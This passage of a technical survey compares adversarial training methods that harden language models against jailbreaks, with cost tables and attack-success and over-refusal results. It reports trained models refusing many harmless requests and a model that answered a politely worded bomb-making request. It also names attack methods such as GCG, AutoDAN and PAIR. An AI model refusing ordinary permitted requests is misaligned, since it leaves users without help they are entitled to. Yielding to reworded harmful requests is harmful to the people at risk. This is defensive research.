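CAT computes parameter gradients only at the final perturbation instead of accumulating them over the ascent steps, so it is PGD training and not a version of FreeLB. In their cost calculation, Xhonneux and colleagues count ten passes to attack each harmful request, then two separate passes for the toward and away losses. The method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) leaves CAT's attack unchanged, and its pseudocode also finishes the loop over ascent steps before computing the loss for the weights.

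FreeLB's saving would also mostly disappear in CAT. In a classifier, one loss supplies the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights. In CAT, the attack pass could supply the gradient for the away loss, but the toward loss is computed on a different reply and needs its own pass. With K ascent steps, CAT takes K + 2 passes per harmful request, while an accumulated update would take 2K. At CAT's K = 10, that would be 20 passes instead of 12.

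Results for CAT are therefore evidence about perturbing embeddings, not about averaging gradients. The closest comparison in the classifier experiments is PGD training.

### CAPO and the preference loss

CAPO, the second method of Xhonneux and colleagues, uses the same attack but needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with the original model, whose probabilities are p₀, and minimizes

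$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid X)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid X)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The published equation has an extra minus sign, which would reward moving away from the target. With the published β of 0.25, the target is 2, meaning that the attacked model's odds of giving the safe reply over the harmful one should be *e*² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds on the clean request. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, so CAPO encourages extreme refusal less than CAT does. The original model is given only clean requests because perturbing its input made training unstable in an earlier version.

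### The cost compared with attacks on text

The main alternative in 2024 was R2D2, which trains on suffixes from GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward computations:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward computations per attack | 2,565 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Parameter updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total computations | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
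| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline figure, 299 times less computation than R2D2, is for CAPO. By the same count, CAT saves even more, using about 700 times less than R2D2, because most of its batch needs no attack.

The difference in dollar cost is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025), by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, puts the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT. Their CAT run took 6 hours 40 minutes on two GPUs, or about 32 seconds per update instead of 3.2. The R2D2 figure comes from its developers, who reported 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. At 1,568 seconds per update, 2,000 R2D2 updates would take 871 hours on one GPU, nearly seven times that total. CAT is clearly cheaper, but in practice the saving may be closer to tenfold than to several hundredfold.

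### Refusals under attack and on harmless requests

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points. They also counted how many of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", the model answered. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
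| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |

Although CAT uses no altered text in training, it gave strong protection against GCG and against AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. On Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, it gave little or no protection against PAIR's rewritten requests.

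CAT also made the models less useful. Mistral-7B's score for conversation quality fell from 6.74 to 5.81 out of 10. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found larger losses when they trained six models with CAT. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, with a correction for length:

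| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

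Mistral-7B had one of the largest drops in attack success and by far the largest drop in win rate. Some of its apparent robustness may come from a general loss of ability or willingness to answer.

### MixAT and rewritten requests

Dékány and colleagues addressed CAT's weakness with MixAT, which rephrases some harmful requests before perturbing their embeddings. It searches for a perturbation around a persuasive paraphrase of the request in half of the batches, and around the plain request in the rest. GAT, the classifier defence by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, combines rephrasing and embedding perturbation in a similar way.

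They ran seven kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if at least one of them worked. To measure excessive refusal, they used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Broken: no defence | Broken: CAT | Broken: paraphrases only | Broken: MixAT | XSTest answered: no defence | XSTest answered: CAT | XSTest answered: MixAT |
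|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

Perturbations and paraphrases gave broad protection only when combined. The combination was less effective when the perturbation was not placed around the paraphrase, and attacks then succeeded on 22.5% of requests on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B.

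However, three of the four models trained with MixAT refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by at most about two points, so a knowledge test alone would not reveal this problem. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the random seed. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B that differed only in seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest requests.

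The attacks are also random, so their results vary between runs. When Dékány and colleagues ran the same five attacks three times on one CAT model, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. PAIR's success rate alone ranged from 5% to 42.5%. MixAT's total stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%, so its lead over CAT is much larger than this variation. In a test on 240 requests that left out the slow GCG attack, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

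MixAT took 4 hours to train and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on the same hardware, but MixAT was faster only because it made 300 updates instead of 760. Including some GCG suffixes in training reduced the broken share on Zephyr-7B from 15% to 7.5%, but made training take nearly eight times as long.

### Why small embedding changes might protect against changed text

Fu and Wang studied this question in a simplified model, a linear transformer that sees N solved regression examples and predicts the answer to one more. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε each. At test time, an attacker instead changes the last M examples by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them. This imitates a suffix attack. For a simplified version of the training loss, Fu and Wang proved that

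$$\text{error under attack}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values σ_i measure how much the trained embedding matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger ε makes the first term smaller, so training in one space can limit the damage from changes in the other.

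The theorem does not fully explain CAT. It gives only an upper bound, and the second term of that bound doesn't shrink as ε grows. Training with a different ε could also change the singular values. The theorem assumes an attacker who can adjust the input by any small amount, whereas a real attacker has to choose whole tokens. The effect may also be tiny at realistic settings. If σ_min were 1, an ε of 0.05 would reduce the first term by about six parts in a million, and halving that term would take an ε of 1, though the simplified model and a real network may differ in scale.

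The theorem suggests keeping the singular values close together, so Fu and Wang added the variance of these values to CAT's loss as a penalty. The win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1% on Vicuna-7B but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. They also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in these runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust.

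Xhonneux and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Across versions of Gemma-2B trained with CAPO, loss under an embedding attack correlated at 0.99 with loss under GCG. The reported *p*-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the result is promising but based on very little data.

### More weight on the hardest requests

CAT averages the adversarial loss equally over the harmful requests in a batch. WARDEN, the method of Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, gives more weight to requests with a high loss. For losses L₁ to L_B, it minimizes

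$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

*r* limits how far the weights may move from equality, κ keeps the calculation stable, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training. Each request's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power L_i/(λ + κ). If three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 71% of the weight when λ + κ = 1 and 29% when λ + κ = 10, which is close to an equal share of 25%.

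The largest gain was for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the average success of four attacks fell from 44.1% to 20.6% and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the same change lowered attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With CAT on Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN stopped every attack, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%.

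The four attacks were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not include PAIR, TAP or PAP, the rewriting attacks that worked best against CAT, so the results don't show whether reweighting fixes that weakness.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Some language models score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a query, rerankers order those passages, and reward models rate a chatbot's replies so that further training can favour good ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) trained all three kinds and tested whether robustness to one attack carried over to others. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage ranks first or a bad reply outscores a good one.

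They compared training on simple edits such as typos and deleted words, gradient-guided token swaps (HotFlip), inserted irrelevant content, paraphrases, and PGD perturbations of the embeddings. A combined method used all of these except paraphrases. Their PGD method takes one ascent step from a random start and trains on the sum of the clean loss and the perturbed loss. This is close to FreeLB with K = 2, except that the first parameter gradient comes from the clean input instead of the random start.

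The table shows the average number of edits an attack needed, with failed attacks counted as the maximum of 512. Higher is better, except in the last column, which gives the success rate of an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence.

| Model | Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% |
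| Retriever | PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | PGD | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% |
| Reranker | Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33% |
| Reward model | PGD | 148 | 123 | 65.8 | 1.99% |
| Reward model | Combined | 276 | 272 | 83.1 | 0.03% |

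PGD training made attacks by edits and swaps somewhat harder in every case, but most of them still succeeded eventually. It barely affected attacks that insert sentences. Training on inserted content nearly eliminated the weakness to insertion in rerankers and reward models, but made rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits. Robustness to one attack therefore carried over only partly to others, and mainly to similar ones.

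PGD also lowered the loss on clean development data for all three kinds of model, and raised average task scores from 57.0 to 58.1 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers. FreeLB similarly improved the clean accuracy of classifiers, whereas CAT reduced clean performance. The task may explain the difference, since Tamber and colleagues perturb ordinary training examples and keep their usual labels, while CAT teaches the model one fixed refusal.

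The researchers then trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from an ordinary reward model and another with rewards from a model that had undergone combined adversarial training. A judge preferred the chatbot trained with the adversarial reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers did not run this test on a reward model trained with PGD alone.

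### Which classifier findings researchers have tested

There is some evidence that single-step training works in generative models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO using one ascent step of full length ε, and GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps. That difference is only four requests, and they tested only this attack. The same training without any perturbation reduced GCG's success rate by 2.5 points, so nearly all of the reduction came from the perturbations.

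In the main text, Xhonneux and colleagues report that a larger perturbation length ε makes a model more robust but less useful. In the appendix, they describe the same plot as showing the opposite, probably by mistake.

Training on outdated attacks also produced less robust models, as one would expect from the classifier work. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's training attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama-3-8B.

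The evidence on gradient masking is limited. Xhonneux and colleagues showed that an embedding attack without a norm bound could still break every model they tested, so the gradients remained usable. That attack doesn't test whether extreme confidence misleads a search over actual tokens, and they did not recalibrate the models before running GCG.

None of these papers compares FreeLB's accumulated update with PGD training in a generative model or tests reuse of dropout masks. Nor do they track robust loss on training and test requests from epoch to epoch, which would reveal robust overfitting. Xhonneux and colleagues did find a related problem, which is that the R2D2 model's refusals depended on how a request was worded. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training were mostly commands. It also refused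 a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but then answered a polite version.
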